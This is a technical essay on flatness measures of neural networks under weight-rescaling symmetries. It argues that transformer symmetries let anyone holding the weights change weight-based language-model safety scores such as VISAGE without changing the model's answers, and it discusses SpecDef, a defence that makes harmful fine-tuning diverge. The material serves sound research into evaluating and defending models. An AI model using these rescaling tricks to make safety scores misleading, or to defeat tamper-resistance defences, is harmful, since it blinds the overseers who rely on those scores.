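| Hessian eigenvalues | 0 and 2 | 0 and 100.01 |
| Average loss after random noise of 0.01 per weight | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first. One training step also changes its slope about fifty times as much, because sharpness and the change in slope are both proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

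### What rescaling does to each measure

Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros. The volume measure therefore rates all such minima as equally flat. The proof starts with a small box of volume $v$ around the minimum, in which the loss stays within the tolerance. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing the second layer's by $\alpha$ moves the box without changing the function each network computes, so the loss stays within the tolerance in the new box too. The new box has volume $v\,\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, a suitable $\alpha$ makes the box arbitrarily large. If they are the same size, the volume stays at $v$, but a large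 enough $\alpha$ moves the box so that it no longer overlaps the original. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of volume $v$, all in one connected region because $\alpha$ can vary continuously.

In the two-weight example, the region with loss below 0.005 is the strip where $w_1w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=10$ the strip has an area of $0.2\ln 10\approx0.46$, and each further tenfold increase in $w_1$ adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, avoid this problem by measuring the probability that a random starting point for training computes the same function as the trained network. Rescaling the trained network doesn't change this probability, because the network still computes the same function.

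Curvature has a different problem, because rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. If we multiply the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide the second by $\alpha$, a given change to a first-layer weight has $1/\alpha$ of its former effect. The curvature along that weight therefore falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$, while curvature in the second layer rises by the same factor. Unless the Hessian at the minimum is zero, some weight has positive curvature $\gamma$. Shrinking that weight's layer by a small enough $\alpha$ raises its curvature to $\gamma/\alpha^2$. The largest eigenvalue and the trace grow too, since both are at least as large as any diagonal entry. So if any minimum generalizes better than a given one, some minimum both generalizes better and is sharper.

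Dinh and colleagues show that, for deeper networks, it doesn't help much to tolerate a few steep directions and check whether most of the others are flat. We can shrink the weights in every layer except the smallest, and enlarge the weights in that layer to compensate. If the Hessian has $r$ nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, this rescaling can push at least $r-n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any bound we choose. With 100,000 curved directions and a smallest layer of 1,000 weights, it can make at least 99,000 directions steep.

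The problem extends beyond ReLUs. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that a broad class of continuous symmetries leads to weight settings with arbitrarily high sharpness, as long as the symmetry acts on some direction in which the loss is curved. One such symmetry inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers.

Shrinking the first layer until its total length is $\epsilon$ can raise the worst-case sharpness in a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The ball then contains a setting in which the first layer is zero, so the network's output does not depend on its input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best network with a constant output, however good the original network was. The same happens with the layers swapped at the point $(10,\,0.1)$, where a step of 0.1 takes $w_2$ to zero and the loss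 to 0.5.

Dinh and colleagues couldn't prove a similar result for Keskar and colleagues' variant, which measures the worst loss only within a random subspace. Rescaling can still change measures that average the loss over small random noise, because that average depends on the trace of the Hessian.

### Symmetries and changes of coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes two operations that are both called "reparameterization". A function-preserving symmetry moves the weights to another point in the same space, where the same loss function has the same value, so $L(T(\theta))=L(\theta)$. A change of coordinates describes the same network with new numbers $\psi=\varphi(\theta)$, so the loss becomes a new function, $\hat L(\psi)=L(\varphi^{-1}(\psi))$. In the paper's simplest example, the new numbers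 are three times the old ones, so a loss of $\sum_i\theta_i^2$, with curvature 2 in every direction, becomes $\sum_i(\psi_i/3)^2$, with curvature 2/9.

Rescaling the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ is a symmetry of the loss. We can instead change coordinates by recording the second weight in hundredths, as $v=100\,w_2$, which turns the loss into $\tfrac12(w_1v/100-1)^2$.

| Network | Top eigenvalue, using $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Top eigenvalue, using $w_1$ and $v$ |
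|---|---|---|
| $w_1=1,\;w_2=1$ | 2 | 1.0001 |
| $w_1=10,\;w_2=0.1$ | 100.01 | 0.02 |

The first network was fifty times flatter than the second in the old coordinates and is fifty times sharper in the new ones, although neither network has changed. Flatness measures compare steps of equal length, and the coordinates determine which steps have equal length.

The results on volume, curvature and the worst loss in a ball all use symmetries, with the architecture and coordinates fixed. Dinh and colleagues also make a separate argument that changes the coordinates. At a minimum of the loss, the new Hessian is $J^\top HJ$, where $H$ is the old Hessian and $J$ holds the derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. They construct changes that stretch or compress only a small ball around a chosen minimum, so they can put a set of minima in almost any order of sharpness. This argument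 is more general than the one from rescaling because it needs no special structure in the network. It's also easier to answer, because someone who has fixed the coordinates in advance can refuse to change them.

Their last example is weight normalization, a common training technique that uses both operations. It replaces a weight vector $w$ with a scale $s$ and a vector $v$ of which only the direction matters, $w=s\,v/\|v\|$. Multiplying $v$ by 10 doesn't change $w$, but it divides the curvature along $v$ by 100, and no other layer has to become sharper. Rescaling $v$ can therefore make any minimum as flat or as sharp along $v$ as we like without changing the network's behaviour.

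Kristiadi and colleagues show that reparameterization can affect a routine calculation. They trained a network, rewrote it with weight normalization, and recomputed an approximate Bayesian score for comparing models, which depends partly on the Hessian. The score fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part from the loss stayed at −143.4. They can undo such changes by also tracking how the new coordinates stretch distances, but this correction doesn't change the earlier values of 2 and 100.01, and they explicitly leave symmetries to future work.

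### Comparing within one parameter space

Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, object that Dinh and colleagues judged two descriptions of a model against a single reference space. They argue instead that we should define and compare flatness relative to each description's own parameter space. This is a fair answer to the argument from coordinates. It rules out comparing the 2 in the first column of the table with the 0.02 in the second, but still allows the usual comparisons between models that share an architecture and a way of storing weights.

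Flatness then depends on the choice of coordinates, so it is no longer a property of a function, or even of a network, alone. The two networks are in opposite orders of flatness in the two columns, and the reply contains no reason to trust one column over the other. The reply also fails against rescaling, because the settings $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are in the same space, with the same coordinates and loss function.

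The measure Pouplin and colleagues propose, the scalar curvature of the loss surface, doesn't fill that gap. At a minimum it equals $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2-\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$, which is zero whenever the loss curves in only one direction, however steeply. It is therefore zero at both points in the two-weight example. They take a lower scalar curvature to imply more robustness to changes in the weights, but in this example the same noise does fifty times as much damage to one network as to the other.

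### How flat rescaling can make a minimum

Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit but can lower it only to a certain minimum. In the two-weight example, $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is never less than $2w_1w_2=2$, so $(1,1)$ is the flattest network that computes $f(x)=x$. More generally, if the two layers contribute $A$ and $B$ to the Hessian trace, rescaling changes the total to $A/\alpha^2+B\alpha^2$, which is never less than $2\sqrt{AB}$. A bad network might therefore stay sharp however we rescale it.

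*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) contains an early version of this reply. The paper argues that rescaling whole layers can't make every sharp minimum flat, because it can't change the ratio between two curvatures in the same layer. The argument is incomplete, because in a ReLU network we can also rescale each hidden unit separately, and that does change such ratios.

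In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) calculate the lowest trace that unit-by-unit rescaling can reach. For a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, this minimum is roughly $\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j|$, where $a_j$ is the outgoing weight of hidden unit $j$ after the unit is rescaled so that its incoming weight vector has length 1.

In two-layer networks that fit their training data perfectly, where the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input, one class of bad solutions has hidden units that point in nearly irrelevant directions. With ReLU units, these solutions are sharper than the theoretical minimum by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ even after the best possible rescaling, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, the factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the labels also contain very little noise and a similar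 network can represent the correct answer almost exactly, any solution generalizes if its lowest trace under rescaling is within a constant factor of the minimum.

Unlike the other replies, this restores a link between flatness and generalization despite the symmetry, but only for the flattest solutions. Vardhan and colleagues accept that a network's raw flatness, without this minimization, may be unrelated to how well it generalizes. They also use Gaussian inputs, and they discuss earlier counterexamples with discrete inputs in which the flattest solutions generalize badly. In their experiments on targets that depend on a single direction and closely match the network's units, the flattest solution generalized for every type of unit except ReLU. This exception matters because Dinh and colleagues proved their theorems for ReLUs.

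### Points that training doesn't reach

Another reply is that training would probably never end at $(10,\,0.1)$, even though that minimum exists. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, analyse the same loss for products of any number of weights. They use the standard fact that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't converge to a minimum whose top eigenvalue $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the error grows if $\lambda>2/\eta$. Gradient descent can therefore settle at $(10,\,0.1)$ only if the step size is below about 0.02, while $(1,1)$ allows any step size below 1. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, cite similar results for stochastic gradient descent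 (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

The starting point also affects which minimum training reaches. With extremely small steps, $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant throughout training. It is 0 at $(1,1)$ and 99.99 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so a network that starts with weights of similar size will never reach the second point. Larger steps usually bring the weights closer in size, since each step multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by $1-\eta^2(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Kreisler and colleagues prove a more general result. For a wide range of starting points and step sizes, a step of gradient descent never increases the sharpness of the minimum that infinitely small steps would reach from the current weights.

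Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on a small ReLU network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. It reached zero training error after 140 passes through its 500 images. At pass 639 they rescaled its weights with $\alpha=5.9$, and its sharpness jumped. When training continued, the steep gradients briefly disrupted the network's perfect fit, but it soon returned to nearly the same function, and its sharpness fell quickly. They describe the rescaled region as "unnatural".

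The same paper contains evidence against relying too heavily on this reply. After the network reached zero training error, ordinary training kept lowering its sharpness without changing its classifications. Switching from plain SGD to the Adam optimizer weakened the correlation between flatness and generalization but had little effect on generalization itself. So flatness can vary for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes, even among points that training does reach.

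SGD doesn't always lead to flat points either. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, construct toy problems in which it favours a sharp minimum over a flat one. Xu and colleagues give a less artificial case, a stack of linear layers trained on noisy labels. They assume that among equally good solutions SGD ends where its gradients fluctuate least. That is the flattest solution only if the noise is equally strong in every output. As the noise becomes more uneven, SGD ends at sharper solutions, with no upper limit on the sharpness, even though flatter solutions with the same loss exist. Experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers, also gave sharper solutions when the noise was less even. The unlimited sharpness is compatible with the $2/\eta$ limit, because their calculation is for very small steps and the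 limit rises as the steps shrink. At a step size of 0.00002, which is fairly typical for fine-tuning a language model, plain gradient descent could settle at a curvature of up to 100,000.

Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that among the minima that standard algorithms find, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, and their theorems don't contradict that observation. But this correlation depends on the training recipe as well as the networks it produces, and it can disappear when the recipe changes. It also can't be relied on if someone edits the weights after training. Rescaling takes one multiplication per weight and no data, and Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef already uses a similar edit to make a model's loss sharper on purpose.

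## Whether language-model safety scores can be changed the same way

Most current language models don't use ReLUs, so the theorems of Dinh and colleagues don't apply to them directly. But these models are transformers, which have their own symmetries, some much larger than the ReLU one. Anyone who has the weights can use these symmetries to change most weight-based safety scores without changing any of the model's answers. VISAGE is partly protected because Peng and colleagues scale their noise to the size of the weights, so scaling a whole matrix doesn't affect the score, although scaling individual neurons does.

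### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector for each word of a text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds two corrections to them. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other words. The second comes from a small network called an MLP, which works on each word separately.

In Llama-style models the MLP has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big].$$

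SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron $j$ has one row $u_j$ in the up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ and one column $d_j$ in the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. Its contribution to the output is proportional to both, so we can rescale one against the other,

$$(u_j,\,d_j)\mapsto(c_j\,u_j,\;c_j^{-1}d_j),$$

with a different positive factor $c_j$ for every neuron. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, notes that this fails for older MLPs that use the GELU function and have no separate gate, because multiplying the input of a GELU by $c$ doesn't multiply its output by $c$.

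Attention has a larger symmetry. Each attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors $W_Vx$ and passes it through an output matrix $W_O$. Averaging is linear, so any invertible matrix $M$ can go between the two:

$$(W_V,\,W_O)\mapsto(MW_V,\;W_OM^{-1}).$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states that the head's output determines only the product of the two matrices. In a head with 128 dimensions, $M$ contains 16,384 freely chosen numbers. Many models save memory by having several heads share one value matrix, and those heads must all use the same $M$.

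The head gets the weights of its average by comparing queries $W_Qx$ with keys $W_Kx$. If word order played no part, any invertible $M$ would work here too, with $W_Q\mapsto MW_Q$ and $W_K\mapsto M^{-\top}W_K$. Most recent models, however, use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns every pair by an angle that depends on the word's position. $M$ must commute with these turns, so all it can do is rotate and stretch each pair:

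$$M=\mathrm{diag}\big(s_1R_{\varphi_1},\,\dots,\,s_{d/2}R_{\varphi_{d/2}}\big),$$

where $R_\varphi$ is a rotation of the plane by the angle $\varphi$. With 128 dimensions, that leaves 64 angles and 64 scales. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates weights to make them easier to store in fewer digits, doesn't use the query–key rotations because there are too few of them to help.

Before each correction, the model normalizes the running vector: it divides the vector by its typical size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$. We can move any part of the gain into the next matrix $W$:

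$$(g,\,W)\mapsto\big(s\odot g,\;W\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big).$$

Every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input needs the same change. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) leaves out normalization symmetries because they are only approximate or depend on the implementation, partly due to a small constant that the software adds before dividing. That constant doesn't matter for this change, because the gain is applied after the division.

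Once the gains are all equal, we can also rotate the running vector. *ARO* (2026) describes applying a rotation $R$ to the output side of every matrix that writes to the vector, and the inverse rotation to the input side of every matrix that reads from it.

LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method that Yang and colleagues used, adds one more symmetry. It stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$ up to a constant. For any invertible $G$ of the right size,

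$$(B,\,A)\mapsto(BG,\;G^{-1}A)$$

gives the same $\Delta W$, and therefore the same model.

### Noise that scales with the weights

Peng and colleagues knew about the scaling problem, so they rescaled their random directions layer by layer "to exclude the effect of scale invariance". Neither their paper nor the instructions for their code defines "layer". The term most naturally means one weight matrix, because they use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

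On that reading, scaling a whole matrix has no effect at all. Let $E$ be a random matrix of norm 1. After we multiply the up-projection by $c$, the perturbed matrix is

$$cW_{\text{up}}+\alpha\,\|cW_{\text{up}}\|\,E=c\,\big(W_{\text{up}}+\alpha\,\|W_{\text{up}}\|\,E\big),$$

which is $c$ times the matrix we would have had without the scaling. The down-projection and its noise shrink by the same factor, and the two factors cancel. Every perturbed copy therefore gives the same answers as before, so the whole safety landscape stays the same.

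If "layer" meant a whole transformer layer, with attention and MLP together, this protection would disappear. Suppose the layer had only an up-projection and a down-projection, with equally many weights and equal norms, and the noise was shared evenly between them. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 would make the noise on the smaller matrix, relative to its weights, about 70 times as large as before.

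### An example with four neurons

The protection also fails when we scale neurons separately, as we can calculate for a small invented example. Suppose an MLP has four neurons whose up-rows and down-columns all have norm 1. Each matrix then has norm 2, and a perturbation of size $\alpha$ adds noise of typical length $\alpha$ to each up-row and down-column. If we multiply the first neuron's up-row by 10 and divide its down-column by 10, the norm of the up-projection rises to $\sqrt{103}\approx10.1$ and that of the down-projection falls to $\sqrt{3.01}\approx1.73$. The noise is still spread evenly over each matrix, although the weights no longer are.

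| Part of the MLP | Norm before | Norm after | Relative noise before | Relative noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-row of the scaled neuron | 1 | 10 | $\alpha$ | $0.51\alpha$ |
| Each of the other up-rows | 1 | 1 | $\alpha$ | $5.07\alpha$ |
| Down-column of the scaled neuron | 1 | 0.1 | $\alpha$ | $8.67\alpha$ |
| Each of the other down-columns | 1 | 1 | $\alpha$ | $0.87\alpha$ |

The unperturbed MLP computes exactly what it did before, but noise now distorts three of the up-rows five times as much and one down-column nearly nine times as much. If the four neurons matter equally and we ignore noise in the gate, the typical error in the MLP's output is proportional to $\|W_{\text{up}}\|\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|$. That product rises from 4 to 17.6, so a perturbation about 4.4 times smaller does the same damage, which makes the safety basin look narrower.

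Like the Hessian trace, the product of the norms has a minimum but no maximum. It reaches its minimum, $\sum_j\|u_j\|\,\|d_j\|$, when the ratio of up-norm to down-norm is the same for every neuron. A trained model probably isn't exactly at that minimum, so a developer could widen the basin by rebalancing the neurons, without further safety training.

A real model has so many neurons that rescaling one has little effect. An eight-billion-weight Llama model has about 14,000 in each layer. If all the neurons in a layer that size are equal, scaling one by 10 raises the output error by less than half a percent, while scaling half of them by 10 raises it about fivefold.

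The VISAGE score, computed literally from its formula, may not change when the basin gets narrower, because the formula excludes points where the attack success rate (ASR) reaches 100%. If ASR jumps from 0% to 100% at a perturbation of 0.3, making the basin 4.4 times narrower lowers a plain average of the safety margin from 62 to 14, but the literal VISAGE score stays at 100.

### Finer normalization

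Peng and colleagues cite Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, for their normalization, but that paper recommends a finer one that scales the noise separately for each filter. In an ordinary layer, a filter is the incoming weights of one neuron. Li and colleagues found that sharpness correlated better with generalization error when they scaled the noise by filter than when they scaled it by layer.

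Their experiments show that unscaled plots can mislead. They trained the same image classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 examples, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, the plot showed the reverse, although small batches still generalized better. The reversal came from the size of the weights, which didn't affect what these networks computed. With filter-by-filter noise, the large-batch solutions looked slightly sharper, in line with their higher test error.

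In the four-neuron example, filter-by-filter noise would fix the up-projection but not the down-projection. Each row of the up-projection would get noise in proportion to its own norm, so the fivefold increase would vanish. A filter in the down-projection is also a row, but each row there has one entry from every neuron's column. If the entries are spread evenly, the shrunken column still gets nearly nine times its former relative noise, and the output error is still about 3.2 times as large as before the rescaling. Removing the effect completely would require scaling the noise by rows in the up-projection and by columns in the down-projection.

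Even that wouldn't be enough for attention, where $M$ can mix dimensions as well as stretch them. Take a head with two value rows, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and two output columns, $o_1$ and $o_2$, all perpendicular and of norm 1. Replace $v_1$ with $v_1+10v_2$ and $o_2$ with $o_2-10o_1$. The head's output is the same, because

$$o_1(v_1+10v_2)^\top+(o_2-10o_1)\,v_2^\top=o_1v_1^\top+o_2v_2^\top.$$

With noise scaled to whole matrices, the error in the head's output grows 51-fold. With noise scaled by value rows and output columns, the error still grows tenfold. The two large terms cancel exactly in the original weights, but independent noise on each doesn't cancel.

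In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspect that this symmetry explains why flatness and generalization have correlated so weakly in transformers. Existing adaptive sharpness measures scale each perturbation to the size of individual weights or filters, which corrects for rescaling but not for multiplication by a general invertible matrix.

### Which scores change

The table shows how applying each symmetry to a finished model affects four measures. For the distance moved in fine-tuning, the same transformation is applied to both the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. "Changes" means that some choice of the factors alters the value.

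| Function-preserving change | VISAGE | Hessian trace | Worst loss in a ball | Distance moved in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a whole matrix, and its partner inversely | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Scale single MLP neurons | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Put a general invertible matrix between values and outputs | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Stretch query and key pairs by different factors | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
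| Move unequal gains into the next matrix | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Rotate queries and keys, or the running vector | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rewrite LoRA factors, measured on the merged weights | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rewrite LoRA factors, measured on the factors | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Rotations don't change the VISAGE score averaged over random directions, provided noise isn't added to the normalization gains. This is because rotations preserve lengths, and evenly spread Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation. A score computed from three sampled directions could still differ slightly.

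Several newer safety scores are easier to change by rescaling than VISAGE is. Chen and colleagues' $\sigma$-basin and Liu and colleagues' robustness gap add equally strong noise to every weight, so they behave like the Hessian trace, and even scaling a whole matrix changes them. In the four-neuron example, the trace rises about 13-fold if all the rows and columns contribute equally to it at first. As in the two-weight example, the ball measure changes because a step of length 0.1 is now enough to erase the first neuron's down-column.

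These symmetries change plots along the line between two models less easily. For fixed factors, each symmetry is a linear map on the weights it changes. Applying the same map to both models also applies it to every point between them, so each point keeps its behaviour. Peng and colleagues' safety curve from base Llama 2 to its chat version therefore stays the same, as long as nobody rescales only one of the models.

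Distance is harder to interpret when fine-tuning happens after the rescaling, because rescaling changes the training itself. Kim shows this with the earlier two-weight network and the Adam optimizer, whose first step moves every weight by the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose the best fit to the data has a slope of zero and the learning rate is 0.01. One step from $(1,\,1)$ lowers the slope from 1 to 0.980, while one step from $(10,\,0.1)$ lowers it to 0.899. Both networks moved the same distance, but the second network's slope changed about five times as much.

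The effect also occurs in language models. Kim rescaled the paired matrices of a partly trained model with 124 million weights, which barely changed its validation loss. After training resumed, the rescaled model ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 3.78 points higher than that of an unedited copy. Kim also proves that no standard optimizer keeps two such copies equivalent when both use the same learning rate. So rescaling might change both how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals and the scores that are supposed to predict this.

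### Testing this on trained models

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that rescales a chat model and recomputes its VISAGE score or any other safety score. The closest tests are in Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients*, which looks at gradients instead. Engineers sometimes use the size of each attention head's gradient to decide which heads to delete. Kim ranked heads this way, rescaled queries against keys or values against outputs, checked that the predictions hadn't changed, and ranked the heads again. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the two rankings typically shared only one of their top three heads.

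Differences between the two rankings sometimes had large effects. In one sentiment classifier, the rankings differed on 4 of the 22 heads to delete. Deleting the heads selected with the original copy's ranking left an accuracy of 50.9%, about chance, while using the rescaled copy's ranking left 94.8%. The two copies made identical predictions before the deletions. Measuring each head's importance by switching it off and observing the outputs gave the same ranking for both copies in all 66 tests.

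These results don't measure how much rescaling distorts comparisons between unedited models. Kim measured the imbalance between paired attention matrices in eight public checkpoints, and factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance them. If half of a layer's heads were at each end of that range, the output error under VISAGE's noise would be only about 3% above its minimum. But these checkpoints were small text and image classifiers, and the figures don't cover individual MLP neurons.

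Larger imbalances can also arise when no one is trying to manipulate a score. Some methods for compressing models shift scale from one matrix to another because evenly sized numbers are easier to round. A developer who measured VISAGE before and after this shift, but before any rounding, could get two different scores for the same function.

A direct test would take little compute. Peng and colleagues' code needs about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor to compute a direction for Llama-2-7B-chat. An experimenter could multiply half the up-rows in every layer by 8, divide the matching down-columns by 8, and recompute the landscape with the same random seeds. Scaling by a power of two normally avoids rounding errors, so the original and rescaled models should give identical answers before they are perturbed. The test should also record the width of the basin, since the score alone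 could miss the change.

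## Whether a metric that changes under rescaling can still mean something

The sceptical argument against flatness measures of safety is short:

1. A flatness score can differ between two weight settings that compute the same function.
2. Two settings that compute the same function are equally robust.
3. So a flatness score doesn't measure robustness.

Rescaling establishes the first premise for almost every score in use. If the second premise is also true, the conclusion follows, but a score that doesn't measure robustness exactly might still correlate with it among the models people actually compare. Even Dinh and colleagues qualify their criticism, calling the link between the geometry of weight space and a function's behaviour "meaningless if not preconditioned on the specific parametrization of the model".

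### Are equivalent weights equally robust?

Input robustness depends only on the function a model computes, so a rescaling that preserves the function can change the model's flatness without changing its robustness. The sceptical argument therefore succeeds for input robustness, and anyone who claims that flatter models resist jailbreaks better needs evidence of a correlation.

For damage robustness, whether such a metric is meaningful depends on the type of damage. Noise of a fixed size degrades the two-weight network at $(10,\,0.1)$ far more than the equivalent one at $(1,\,1)$, so a score that separates them reflects a real difference. But rounding every weight to three significant digits produces errors proportional to the weights, so it affects both networks about equally.

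Rescaling a network usually changes its training robustness, because it changes what gradient descent does next. *Path-SGD* demonstrates the effect on gradient descent using image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, rescaling up to 2,000 randomly chosen units by factors of roughly ten before training. The rescaled networks started out computing the same functions as the originals, but they learned far worse under SGD and a related method called AdaGrad. In many cases their error rates were too high to fit on the published plots. These networks were learning from scratch, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in fine-tuning.

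Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, works out the effect exactly for a single ReLU unit that learns to copy another one. The unit has an output weight $a$ and a vector of input weights $w$. Its function depends only on the product $a\|w\|$ and the direction of $w$, so rescaling changes nothing but the imbalance

$$\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2,$$

which stays constant under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Wang proves that if $D$ is large, a unit with $\delta=+D$ lines up with its target in a time proportional to $1/D$, while an equivalent unit with $\delta=-D$ takes a time proportional to $D$. The second is therefore slower by a factor that grows as $D^2$. Both eventually learn the same function, so the difference matters most when training stops early, as fine-tuning usually does.

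The same example shows that two units with the same raw sharpness score can differ in training robustness. For a target of size 1 and $D=32$, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the solution is $(a^2+\|w\|^2)/2$, which is about 16 for both units. But the curvature in the directions that turn the unit towards its target is $a^2/2$, which is about 16 for one unit and 0.016 for the other. Near the solution, the first unit therefore turns about a thousand times as fast as the second. So the failure of the sceptic's second premise shows only that a score that changes under rescaling could measure something real, not that any particular score does.

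### How much depends on the optimizer

Rescaling affects some optimizers much more than others. The table shows one training step from each of the two equivalent networks that compute $f(x)=x$, on data that a slope of zero would fit best.

| Update rule | New slope from (1, 1) | New slope from (10, 0.1) | Ratio of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 50 |
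| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.899 | 5 |
| Natural gradient, learning rate 0.02 | 0.9801 | 0.9800 | 1.0 |
| Natural gradient with damping of 1, learning rate 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 1.5 |

Adam's equal-sized steps reduce the effect but don't remove it, since the same distance is a much larger fraction of 0.1 than of 10.

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient $g$ by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $F$. Suppose a fixed linear map $T$, such as a rescaling, takes one weight setting to an equivalent one. The gradient there is $T^{-\top}g$ and the Fisher matrix is $T^{-\top}FT^{-1}$, so the step is

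$$-\eta\,(T^{-\top}FT^{-1})^{-1}\,T^{-\top}g=T\,(-\eta F^{-1}g).$$

This is the original step with the same rescaling applied, so the two networks still compute the same function afterwards, however large the step.

However, $F$ must have an inverse. In a network with a rescaling symmetry it doesn't, because moving the weights along the symmetry leaves the outputs unchanged. One can use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse, as in the third row of the table, or add a constant to the diagonal of $F$ (damping). Both make the result depend on the choice of weights again. This effect is small for the pseudo-inverse when the steps are small, but it can be large for damping, which Kristiadi and colleagues note is the standard fix in practice.

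Changes of coordinates cause a similar problem. According to *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018), natural gradient steps keep equivalent networks equivalent only to first order. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) likewise finds that, in general, only infinitely small steps are independent of the coordinates.

Kristiadi and colleagues also show that plain gradient descent isn't inherently worse in this respect. With infinitely small steps, it follows the same path in any coordinates if we convert the rule for measuring distance along with the weights. Ordinary training code skips this conversion and measures distance using the weights as stored. The 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes several optimizers that rescaling doesn't affect, but Rosati and colleagues point out that SGD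 and Adam remain the most common choices.

### SpecDef as a test case

Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef is the clearest test of this on large language models, because it raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values (stretch factors) of a weight matrix by a number $\alpha$ and inserts an extra linear layer that shrinks the same directions by a factor of $\alpha$.

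For a network with a single weight of 1, this produces the earlier two-weight network, with weights $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha=1{,}000$, the curvature is about a million, and gradient descent can't settle at the solution unless its learning rate is below 0.000002. Rosati and colleagues prove a related result for deeper networks. They show that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least proportional to the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix, as long as neighbouring parts of the network line up well enough with that matrix. They also observe that many language models learn almost nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001. If $\alpha$ is large enough, someone using a standard optimizer therefore has to choose between a learning rate that is too small to have much effect and one that wrecks the model.

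In the main experiments, they enlarged the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at five learning rates and with three random seeds. One task was relearning hazardous biology knowledge that had been removed from the model, scored by accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The other was fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, which they also tried on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA. They stopped training when the score passed 60% or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they call divergence.

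The table gives the average final score at one learning rate per model.

| Training | No change | $\alpha=1{,}000$ | $\alpha=10{,}000$ | $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning | 66% after 26 steps | 24%, all runs diverged | 22%, all runs diverged | 20%, all runs diverged |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful data | 65% after 63 steps | 62%, some runs diverged | 27%, some runs diverged | 3%, all runs diverged |
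| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful data | 61% after 580 steps | 67%, some runs diverged | 26%, all runs diverged | not reported |

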